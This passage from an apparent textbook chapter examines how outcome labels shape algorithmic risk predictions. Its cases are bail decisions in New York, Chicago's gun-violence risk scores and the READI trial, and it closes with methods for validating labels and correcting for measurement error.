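The best-known study of prediction in bail decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used only failure to appear as its main label. It started with all 1.46 million arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, of which about 758,000 led to a decision about pretrial release. (In most of the rest, the case ended at the first hearing or the police had released the person with a ticket to appear later.) Judges released about 74% of the defendants who faced a release decision. Of those released, about 15% missed a court date, 26% had a new arrest and 4% had a new arrest for a violent crime.

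The researchers trained their algorithm on data from released defendants. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no questions, with each set built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race or sex. For brevity, the researchers call missed court dates "crime", so the paper's headline figures for crime are easy to misread.

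Among the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released almost half, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

In a simulation, the researchers ranked defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest. If the court jailed as many people as the judges had, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. With as many missed dates as before, it could jail 41.9% fewer people. Both scenarios release some defendants whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from released defendants with similar records. Their estimates could be badly wrong if judges jailed people because of something they saw in the courtroom that wasn't in the data, such as a defendant's manner.

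### Comparing lenient and strict judges

To avoid guessing, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. The courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants within the same courtroom and shift.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants.

| | Released | Missed a court date |
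|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 20 with the highest predicted risk | 70 | 8 |

The strict judge jails 20 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 6 of the lenient judge's 18 missed court dates, leaving 12. To test the algorithm, the researcher selects the 20 people it rates riskiest among the 90 the lenient judge released. Because all 90 were released, the researcher can look up whether those 20 missed court. If 10 of them did, jailing the 20 would have left 8 missed dates, compared with the strict judge's 12. If 6 of the 10 riskiest missed court, the algorithm could have matched the strict judge's 12 by jailing 10 extra people instead of 20.

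The real results were close to this example. When the researchers started from the most lenient fifth of judges, the algorithm could match the stricter judges' reductions in missed court dates by jailing roughly half as many additional people. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because it involves no guesses about anyone's behaviour. But it tests only the choice of whom else to jail, so it can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail.

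### Goals that the label leaves out

A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may be predicting badly, or may be trying to prevent something else. Omitted payoffs make it hard to tell these apart. Suppose a judge cares about two harms and regards a violent crime as ten times as bad as a missed court date:

expected harm = chance of missing court + 10 × chance of violence

Suppose a judge weighs violence ten times as heavily as a missed court date. A defendant with a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of violence then scores 0.40, while a defendant with a 10% chance of missing court and an 8% chance of violence scores 0.90. The judge would jail the second defendant before the first, but an algorithm trained to predict missed court dates would do the opposite. Researchers who counted only missed dates would credit the algorithm with an improvement, though the judge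 would consider its choice a serious mistake.

To check whether their algorithm's gains came at the expense of other goals, Kleinberg and colleagues measured other outcomes under the rule trained on missed court dates. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. These reductions were possible because the judges' decisions left a lot of room for improvement, and because people who often miss court also tend to be arrested more often. The check still relies on arrests, which are an imperfect record of offending.

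They then checked whether jailing the people with the highest predicted risk would mean jailing more Black and Hispanic people. The table compares the judges with three versions of the algorithm that jail the same number of defendants.

| Who chooses | Change in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, no limits | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
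| Algorithm, same racial mix as the judges | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, same release rate for every race | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

The unrestricted algorithm slightly raised the Black share of those detained. Requiring equal release rates lowered that share by 8.5 points from the judges' figure and gave up less than two points of the gain. To do this, a court would have to use race when setting the cut-offs, which US law may not allow.

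These checks cover only goals that appear in the records. A judge may release a mother because nobody else can look after her children, or a man because he would lose his job after three days in jail. The algorithm would give those reasons no weight, and nobody could tell from the data that anything had gone wrong.

If a New York judge jails people to prevent violence, a researcher could treat that as a reasonable goal missing from the label, or as a goal the law doesn't allow the judge to pursue. Under the second view, the researcher should not build that goal into the algorithm.

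### Separating mistakes from preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' choices, so conclusions about how judges decide require assuming that they all have the same goals and equally good private information. To allow for unknown goals, Rambachan examined each judge separately in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2021; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2024). He tested whether any consistent goals, combined with any private information, could explain that judge's decisions.

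The test requires that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk and not how much the judge minds jailing the person. Without this restriction, a researcher could attribute any decision to the judge's preferences.

Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants of the same race and age whom a model rates as low risk. The judge releases 95, and 5 of those released miss court. Even if all 5 jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total would be only 10. A second judge sees a similar 100, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 4 miss court. So at most 6 of the 20 people the second judge jailed, or 30%, would have missed court. Suppose the second judge also releases people of that race and age from a high-risk group, and 45% of them miss court. This judge has jailed safer people while releasing riskier ones, and no private information or consistent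 view about the harm of jail can justify that.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that at least 20% of the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases made mistakes of this kind. These judges reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The result held when the researchers let judges' preferences depend on the defendant's race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. It could still be misleading if judges cared directly about something else in the file. For example, a judge who jailed people with violent records to protect the public, despite their low risk of missing court, might appear to have misjudged that risk.

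Rambachan is more cautious than Kleinberg and colleagues about letting an algorithm decide bail cases. For judges who made mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at those extremes did at least as well as the existing system. It improved a pessimistic estimate of social welfare, which combined missed court dates with the use of jail, by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm decide every case could reduce welfare by up to 25%, depending on how much weight society gives to each harm.

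### Measuring discrimination when some outcomes are missing

Differences in leniency between judges can also help measure discrimination. A lower release rate for Black defendants could reflect a higher risk of misconduct, but the court observes misconduct only among people it releases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used these differences to estimate what each group's average risk would be if judges had released everyone.

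The two judges in the earlier example illustrate the method. The strict judge released 70% of defendants, of whom 17% missed court, and the lenient judge released 90%, of whom 20% did. If the share who miss court keeps rising in a straight line with the release rate, a judge who released everybody would see about 21% miss court, so about 79 in every 100 defendants would attend. For every 100 defendants, the strict judge released 58 who attended, which is 73% of the 79 who would attend if everybody were released.

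Suppose those defendants were white, and that Black defendants before the same judge also had an average risk of 21%. If the judge released 60 of every 100 Black defendants and 50 attended court, the judge released only 63% of the Black defendants who would have attended (50 of 79). The judge therefore treated white and Black defendants differently even though they would have behaved the same way. A full comparison also requires the same calculation for defendants who would have missed court.

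With this method, Arnold and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges releasing people of equal risk at different rates. The method counts any such disparity as discrimination, even if it comes from a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on Black defendants. The estimate depends on extending the line correctly beyond the most lenient judges. It also depends on the label, which counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people, the method will overstate Black defendants' risk and understate the discrimination against them.

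### Flight and forgotten court dates

Failure to appear has an advantage over rearrest, because courts know who turned up without relying on the police. But a missed date is a poor measure of flight, since a person who leaves the state to escape trial gets the same label as someone who mixed up the date or couldn't get to the courthouse.

Experiments with reminders give some idea of how many missed court dates are not attempts to flee. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in Science in 2020 that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders in New York City reduced failures to appear by 13% to 21%. People who come to court because of a clearer form or a reminder were not trying to flee, so at least that share of the missed dates had a more ordinary cause. The study covered low-level offences, and people facing long sentences have more reason to flee.

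Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing equitable algorithms* that many people also blame transport for missing court, and that the resulting warrant can lead to days or weeks in jail. Several members of the team also ran a trial of automated reminders with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Judges issued warrants over missed court dates for 12.1% of clients who did not get the automated reminders and 9.7% of those who did. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.6% without the reminders and 5.2% with them.

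A court choosing whom to remind, drive or jail needs a different prediction for each. For any remedy, the useful quantity is

benefit = chance of missing court without the remedy − chance of missing court with it.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court. One is forgetful, and reminders would lower the chance to 10%. The other plans to flee, and reminders would change nothing. A model that predicts failure to appear would give both the same score. Jail would stop both from missing court, but text reminders would remove most of the forgetful defendant's risk with far less harm. The best target for a decision about jail is therefore whether the person would miss court even with reminders and a lift to court.

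Imai and colleagues develop this idea for cash bail and rearrest. They divide defendants into four types:

- "safe", who would not be rearrested under either decision
- "preventable", who would be rearrested only if released without bail
- "hopeless", who would be rearrested either way
- "backlash", who would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because jail cost them a job

An ordinary risk score predicts what happens without bail, so it rates both "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants as high risk, although bail would help with only the first type. It also rates "backlash" defendants as low risk, even though bail would make their outcomes worse. Researchers cannot label individuals by type because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. They can estimate the average results of different policies if they know everything the judges knew, or if they assign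 bail at random. The paper provides a way to evaluate decisions but does not build a working score.

A limited budget can also force a choice between getting the most people to court and dividing help equally. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 white and 5,000 Black defendants, in which a ride to court cost $5 a mile and Black defendants lived further away. They assumed that everyone offered a ride would attend. With $10,000 to spend, the city could gain at most 730 appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally would gain 710. When the researchers described a similar choice to 144 people, only 19% preferred the plan that kept the most people out of jail, so respondents evidently cared about more than the number of appearances.

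New remedies can also make old labels obsolete. If a court starts sending reminders, a model trained on earlier years will overstate the risk that forgetful defendants will miss court. The legal scholars Koepke and Robinson called such forecasts "zombie predictions" in 2018. The court would need to retrain the model on cases from after the reminders began.

### How judges use the tools

New York City's assessment predicts its label fairly well. A validation study of cases from 2022 and 2023 found a 79.6% probability that the assessment would rank a random person who attended every court date above a random person who didn't. Among people it recommended for release without conditions, 90% of those released attended every date. That figure leaves out people whom judges kept in jail despite the recommendation.

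Goh and colleagues compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table covers defendants whom the tool recommended for release without conditions.

| Charge | Share whom judges released without conditions |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% |
| Violent felony | 30% |
| Violent felony involving a firearm or other weapon | 11% |

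The researchers conclude that judges need training, because a violent charge does not make a person less likely to return to court. They assume judges are trying to predict attendance. The pattern would fit at least as well if judges understood the risk of a missed court date but were worried about violence, which they aren't legally allowed to use as a reason for bail. If so, a more accurate score for attendance would change little. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the judges had looked at the recommendations.

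The tool's recommendations also reflect some concern about violence. Among people with borderline scores, those charged with a violent felony need a higher predicted chance of attendance to be recommended for release than those charged with a misdemeanour, although people charged with violent felonies attend more reliably. The tool's developers expected judges to want this. So even when a label fits the law, the recommendations can reflect another goal if someone builds it into the cut-off.

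The choice of label may also have affected racial disparities. The tool recommended unconditional release for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants. Goh and colleagues suggest that it avoids the disparities found in some other tools because those tools predict rearrest. Judges reintroduced a gap in violent felony cases, where they followed recommendations for release for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Differences in charges, records and other factors explained about half of that 17-point gap.

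In 9,855 Utah cases, Imai and colleagues randomly decided whether the judge would see the PSA. Their counts imply that, among defendants the PSA recommended releasing without cash bail, judges did so for 20% when they didn't see it and 28% when they did. The PSA therefore changed some decisions, but judges who saw it still required bail from most of the people it recommended releasing.

Whether judges improve on a tool when they overrule it depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* concludes that adopting these tools has done little to reduce money bail and detention because judges frequently ignore the recommendations.

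Courts also need to know whether staff calculate the scores correctly. San Francisco's pretrial agency completed 8,134 PSAs in 2025. The sheriff's office reviewed the accuracy of about 22 of them (0.27%), and the Superior Court of California (2026) objected that such a small sample left a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points.

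## Predicting who will be shot instead of who will be arrested

Police in Chicago learn of nearly everyone who is shot there, but they rarely catch the shooter. A model that predicts victims therefore has a far more complete label than one that predicts arrests for shootings or, like some court risk scores, violent rearrests. The Chicago police first scored people as possible victims, and later as possible victims or offenders. Officers used both sets of scores to look for offenders.

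### The Strategic Subject List

Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago Police Department used models built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology to rate people's risk of involvement in gun violence. The first five versions produced scores known as the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth and last sorted people into risk tiers under a different name.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, which estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two features: the number of homicide victims whom police had arrested together with that person, and the number whom police had arrested together with one of that person's co-arrestees.

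In March 2013, headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people and let them decide what to do with it. In more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts that acted on it told officers to visit the people listed or to make contact if they noticed them.

Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on the list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not, but they were about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched comparison group. The police department's explanation was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting, which means they treated a high risk of being killed as a reason to suspect someone of shooting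 others.

Later versions predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning a victim or offender in a shooting. The score did not distinguish between the two, although a likely victim may need protection and a likely shooter restraint. Records of offenders are also less complete than records of victims, because police can record an offender only if they identify one.

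The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how police used the scores. The scores helped police select people for visits that offered social services, but anyone visited could face harsher charges if arrested later. District commanders could also use a score to help choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read.

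Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, and by July 2018 this covered 399,412 people. It included people arrested once for a non-violent misdemeanour but not gunshot victims with no arrests. The features included arrests that never led to a conviction. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed gang members in the department's own data.

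The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and nobody evaluated the second to fifth versions. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. It had made no plan to pay for the model or run it without the outside researchers, and had never obtained a copy of the algorithm from them.

### Why being shot is a better label

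*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) also used Chicago police data, but predicted only whether a person would be shot. In the first half of the 2010s, police made an arrest in under half of the city's homicides and fewer than 10% of its non-fatal shootings. Because so many shooters were unidentified, nobody could check whether a model that predicted shooting arrests was accurate or biased in predicting who shoots people.

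The researchers give several reasons to think police records include nearly all victims. Illinois requires health care providers to report gunshot wounds, and surveys of jail inmates have found that almost all of those who had been shot sought medical care. The police counted 2,639 victims in 2019, while the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group that draws on news reports as well as police information, counted 2,641. Deaths made up 14% to 17% of recorded shootings in Chicago, compared with a national estimate of 22%, and that share would be unusually high if many survivors were missing from the records.

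None of these checks compares racial groups, so they do not directly show that the records are equally complete for each group. But if very few victims are missing overall, a large difference between groups is unlikely.

### How accurate the predictions were

The researchers linked 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019 to individuals. They included anyone with at least one arrest, or two reports of being a crime victim, in the 50 months before a prediction. The sample had 643,975 people across four periods. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, as did the bail algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues. Its 1,411 features covered demographics, past arrests and victimisation, and the records of people involved in the same incidents.

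The researchers trained the model on earlier periods, then tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from 1 April 2018. If they had instead split people at random within one period, two friends shot in the same dispute could have ended up one in the training data and the other in the test data, making the model look more accurate than it was.

Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6%) were shot within the 18 months, compared with 0.9% of everyone with a score and about 0.2% of people in the city. These figures come from the paper's July 2024 revision. In the June 2022 version, the rate for the top 500 was 13%. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the paper in 2026.

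A much simpler model did nearly as well. Of the 4,244 people the full model ranked highest, 486 were shot during the test period, compared with 419 for a linear regression with ten features. The researchers chose this cut-off because 4,244 people were shot in the city during that period. When they removed all information about a person's associates, the full model's count was 483. The count was 330 for a model that used only information about associates, as the first Strategic Subject List did.

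### Predicted and actual victims by group

To check for bias, the researchers added up the predicted risks of everyone in each group to get the group's predicted number of victims. For example, 100 people with a 2% risk each add up to two predicted victims. The table combines the paper's age groups.

| Group | People shot in the city | People shot who had a score | Victims the model expected | People among the 4,244 highest scores |
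|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,982 | 2,211 | 2,025 | 3,868 |
| Black women | 449 | 227 | 184 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 577 | 312 | 354 | 370 |
| Hispanic women | 88 | 35 | 32 | 0 |
| White men | 72 | 32 | 41 | 5 |
| White women | 16 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Other or incomplete records | 60 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The model predicted about 8% fewer victims among Black men than there were. If heavy policing had inflated their scores, it would have predicted too many. Black men made up 76% of the predicted victims and 78% of the actual victims who had a score. The clearest overestimate was for Hispanic men. The model predicted 354 victims among them, and 312 were shot.

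The totals were this close even though the features came from a police department whose arrests may be biased. Suppose police arrest Black men twice as readily as white men for the same behaviour. Two arrests then indicate less risky behaviour for a Black man than for a white man. A model of future arrests would repeat this distortion. A model of gunshot injuries can instead learn how often men with each kind of record were shot, and so give arrests less weight for Black men. It can do this only if its features reveal race, at least indirectly. When Heller and colleagues removed race from the features, 501 of the 4,244 people the model ranked highest were shot, slightly more than when race was included.

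### What the better label does not fix

Predictions can be accurate for a group as a whole but wrong about individuals in it. Two young Black men might be equally likely to be shot, but one has five arrests because he lives on a heavily patrolled street, while the other has one arrest for the same behaviour. If nothing in the data reflects the difference in patrols, the first man will get a higher score. The group's average could still be right, but a programme with one place would choose the first man because officers patrol his street more.

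The model also gives no score to people with little or no recent police contact, who accounted for 1,417 of the 4,244 victims. About three-quarters of the Black men who were shot had a score, compared with roughly half of the Black women and Hispanic men. A better label cannot fix this, because the police have too little information about the people without scores to make a prediction.

The 4,244 people with the highest scores included only 11% of the city's shooting victims. Women made up 13% of all victims, but only one of the 4,244 was a woman. Heller and colleagues suggest that domestic shootings may be harder to predict from police records, though their data do not include the circumstances of each shooting.

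The model does not identify shooters either. Of the top 500 people, 32 were arrested for a shooting during the test period, a rate 32 times that of everyone with a score. This suggests that the risks of being shot and of shooting someone overlap, but arrest counts have the gaps that led the researchers to avoid arrests as a label. The data cannot show whether the model is better or worse at finding shooters than the methods police already use.

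### Services instead of enforcement

The researchers' case for using the scores to offer services, like Mayson's case for answering high risk with support, depends largely on how much harm mistakes do. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, 417 were not shot during the 18 months. An unneeded job or counselling place would probably not hurt them, but a stop or search would restrict their freedom, and the score gives police little reason to think they will shoot anyone.

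A score alone may also not give an officer the "reasonable suspicion" the law requires for a stop or the "probable cause" it requires for an arrest. Police could raise a person's score by arresting them, then use the higher score to justify more attention. The abstract of the journal version says that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" police from using the predictions to target enforcement. Offering services based on a score also requires care, because the offer could stigmatise or endanger the person who receives it.

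To estimate what prevention could be worth, Heller and colleagues valued each shooting at $2.3 million in 2024 dollars. The figure comes from a 1998 survey that asked US adults how much they would pay to reduce gun violence. For the top 500, the calculation is

83 victims × $2.3 million = $190.9 million

$190.9 million × ½ ÷ 500 people = $190,900 per person.

A programme that halved the group's risk would therefore be worth up to $190,900 per participant. For the top 4,200 people, whose average risk is lower, the figure is $133,071. The 50% reduction is an assumption. If a programme cut the first group's risk by only a tenth, it would be worth up to $38,180 per participant.

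The people at greatest risk may also not be the ones a programme would help most, as with the hospital's care programme and the bail reminders. But a trial needs high-risk participants to show whether a programme works at all. The researchers calculated that a trial able to detect a halving of risk would need 680 people with scores in the top 1%, or 1,092 with scores in the next 1%.

### The READI Chicago trial

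READI Chicago offered men at high risk an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. A model closely related to Heller and colleagues', but without race as an input, selected some of the men. Outreach workers and jail, prison and parole staff referred others. The programme gave community organisations publicly available information about the men the algorithm selected, but gave the police no information.

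*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place in a programme or to a control group. The men referred were in great danger. Over 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men. About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme.

The trial's main outcome was an index of three measures: being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. READI had no statistically significant effect on the index. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men. This drop was not statistically significant after adjustment for testing several outcomes.

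The choice of outcome affected the trial's results as well as the predictions. The index gave its three measures equal weight (UChicago Crime Lab, 2023). Early results suggested a 19% fall in victimisation but a 16% rise in arrests for other serious violence (UChicago Crime Lab, 2022). With equal weights, that rise partly cancels the improvement in shootings, even though shootings do far more harm. When the researchers instead weighted crimes by their cost to society, they estimated statistically significant savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant.

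Two of the three measures also rely on arrests. This matters less in a randomised trial than in a risk score, because police should catch about the same share of shooters in both groups. If they do, the percentage drop will be about right, though the arrest counts will miss most of the shootings. The comparison would be misleading if the programme changed how easily police could find or identify the men.

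Bhatt and colleagues found the most promising results among men referred by outreach workers, a group they had planned to examine separately. These men's arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43%. Both declines remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The declines came mostly from men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk.

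Outreach workers seem to have chosen men who were likely to accept the offer rather than those it would help most. Heller and colleagues note that most of the men the workers referred did not respond to the programme. The algorithm could identify men in danger but not those who were ready to take part. Combining its predictions with outreach workers' judgement might work better than using either alone, though no trial has yet tested this as its main question.

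## Methods for choosing, testing and correcting a target

Heller and colleagues could train their model to predict who would be shot because nearly all gunshot victims appear in Chicago's police records. Most developers have no record that complete and must choose among flawed ones. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues divide the work into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses recorded data to stand in for the intended outcome. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict that data. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because nobody recorded the intended outcome.

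Researchers often skip the measurement step too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with an algorithm's help and found that the researchers in 66 of them had assumed that the label and the intended outcome were the same.

### Working from the decision to the label

A developer can choose a label in this order:

1. State the decision and the outcome that should guide it, before looking at the available data.
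2. List every recorded outcome that might stand in for it.
3. Find out who creates each record, and for whom it is missing.
4. Compare the candidates with one another and with any outside evidence.
5. Correct the best candidate, collect a better one, or abandon the model.

For the first step, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*). In their example, a child welfare hotline worker deciding whether a report of abuse needs investigation would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

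No database contains the answer, but the agency has two possible substitutes. One is another call about the same child within six months. The agency has this record for every family, but it suffers mainly from label bias, because people may call when nothing is wrong and are more likely to call about poor families and families of colour even when the danger to the child is the same. The other is removal of the child from home within two years. The main problem here is selective labels, because removal can happen only after an investigation, so the outcome is missing for families the agency never investigated.

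The same method can test a proposed label. In the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues credit to a 2018 study of child welfare screening, the developer supposes that the model predicts the label perfectly and asks what problems would remain. For example, a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would still miss three-quarters of the people who reoffend in South.

Tracing a record to its source can reveal mundane faults as well as prejudice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how the British benefit Universal Credit measured monthly income. The system added up wages over a month that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

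Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of error to look for.

| Source of error | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Does the record differ from the intended outcome? | Police miss an offence |
| Intervention effects | Did the earlier decision change the outcome? | Extra care keeps a patient out of hospital |
| Selective labels | Who has no recorded outcome? | Applicants whom the firm rejected |
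| Selection bias | Do the people with outcomes differ from the rest? | Judges release mostly low-risk defendants |
| Confounding | Did decision-makers use relevant information that the data lack? | A recruiter notices a strength in an interview |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it.

### Testing candidate labels against one another

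Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tests from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long measured things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. The tests assess construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. The definitions below follow Coston and colleagues, except that of hypothesis validity, which comes from *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models used as evaluators.

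| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the label look plausible? | Arrests have an obvious connection with crime |
| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the intended outcome? | Scanning speed leaves out a cashier's help to colleagues |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare health costs with blood tests |
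| Discriminant validity | Can it be told apart from related but different things? | Check whether arrests rise with patrols when offending does not |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict later events that it should? | Check whether children at high risk of removal later suffer injuries |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Check whether measured offending falls as adults grow older |

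Face validity is a weak test, useful mainly for ruling out bad targets. Convergent validity, which compares the target with a second measure of the same outcome, is a stronger test, but Coston and colleagues warn that the second measure may share the first one's faults. Convictions correlate strongly with arrests partly because both depend on the police.

The predictive test provides stronger evidence when the later event is recorded by a different source. Developers of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that children with a high predicted risk of removal from home were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Hospitals do not decide which children the agency removes, so this is good evidence that removal is related to harm. But the relationship may be weaker for some groups, so developers need to repeat these tests within each group, as the health cost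 study showed.

When several labels are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one and checking how well it predicts the others, a method they call outcome cross-validation. The comparison of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions was an example. If models trained on two labels select very different people, the developer has to find out why before choosing either label. Both labels may be sound if the models select the same people, but they may also share a fault.

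### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a record is wrong can correct the predictions. Let the false-positive rate, a, be the share of people without the intended outcome who are recorded as having it. Let the false-negative rate, b, be the share of people with the outcome who are recorded as not having it. These rates measure errors in the label, while the COMPAS error rates discussed earlier measure errors in the score.

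If p is a person's true probability of the outcome, the probability that the record shows it is

observed probability = (1 − b) × p + a × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed probability − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

In the example of North and South, police arrest nobody by mistake, so a is 0 in both neighbourhoods. They miss half the offences in North and three-quarters in South, so b is 0.50 and 0.75.

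North: 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 20%

South: 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 20%

The correction recovers the equal reoffending rates that the arrest records concealed. A court could then apply one cut-off to both neighbourhoods.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is 1 − b. Suppose the developer estimates it wrongly in South.

| Detection rate assumed in South | Estimated reoffending rate in South |
|---|---|
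| 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% (correct) | 20% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% (same as North) | 10% |

If the estimate of South's detection rate is too low, South looks more dangerous than North, which reverses the original error. The last row assumes equal detection and gives the same two-to-one ratio as the uncorrected scores. A five-point error has less effect in North, where assumed detection rates of 45% and 55% give reoffending rates of 22% and 18%.

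Even a small share of false arrests can change the estimates substantially. If police wrongly arrested 2% of the people who did not reoffend, the reoffending rate estimated from the same arrest records would be 16.7% in North and 13.0% in South. The correction also magnifies chance error. With 1,000 people, the margin of error for South's 5% arrest rate is about 1.35 percentage points either way, and dividing by 0.25 increases it to 5.4 points.

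The formula assumes that a and b are the same for everyone in the group, whatever their other features. This assumption would fail if police in South watched people on parole more closely than others. The data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. For example, if 30% of some set of people in South were rearrested, a detection rate of 25% would imply that 120% of them had reoffended. The two error rates must also add up to less than 1, because otherwise the record is either unrelated to the outcome or negatively correlated with it.

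*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) builds the correction into training by changing the penalty for each wrong prediction. With the error rates in South, for each rearrested person the program counts four reoffenders and subtracts three people from the non-reoffenders. The 50 rearrested people then count as 200 reoffenders, and the other 950 count as 800 non-reoffenders. The program trains on the totals that complete records would give, although it still has no record of which individuals the police missed.

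To estimate a and b, a developer needs two facts from outside the record, called anchors. One might be a set of people who certainly do not have the outcome, such as patients with a negative result on a highly accurate test. Any positive labels among them must be false, so the share of positive labels gives a. Similarly, the share of negative labels among people who certainly have the outcome gives b. The average rate of the outcome, perhaps from a survey, can also serve as an anchor. If a is 0 and a survey shows that 20% of people in South reoffend, the recorded rate of 5% implies that b is 0.75.

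### When nobody knows the error rates

A developer without anchors can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how wrong the record would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The earlier COMPAS example showed one possible pattern of hidden reoffending, but the method of Fogliato and colleagues gives limits that hold for every pattern.

The analyst first assumes a number of hidden reoffenders, then distributes them between the risk ratings to find the highest and lowest possible error rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 white defendants, 390 were rearrested and 120 were hidden reoffenders. About 140 of the 610 people with no new arrest had a higher-risk rating. If all 120 hidden reoffenders were among those 140, the false positive rate would be 20 out of 490, or 4%. If none were, it would be 140 out of 490, or 29%. The same method gives a false negative rate between 37% and 60%.

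The corresponding rates for Black defendants were 45% and 28%. If the records for Black defendants are complete, hidden reoffending could therefore change the size of the gaps that ProPublica found but not their direction, wherever the 120 people are.

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is more fragile. The scores appeared to be calibrated across races, but Fogliato and colleagues calculated that they would fail one standard test if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without it being recorded. On another test, the scores could fail once unrecorded reoffenders made up 7% of white defendants, whatever scores those reoffenders had.

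The method can also show how a tool that seems biased might not be. The researchers' risk score, built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. If the records had missed 1,001 white reoffenders, 6.9% of all white reoffenders, the score could have been calibrated. This again assumes complete records for Black offenders, so the figure measures how much more reoffending police would have to miss among white offenders than among Black offenders.

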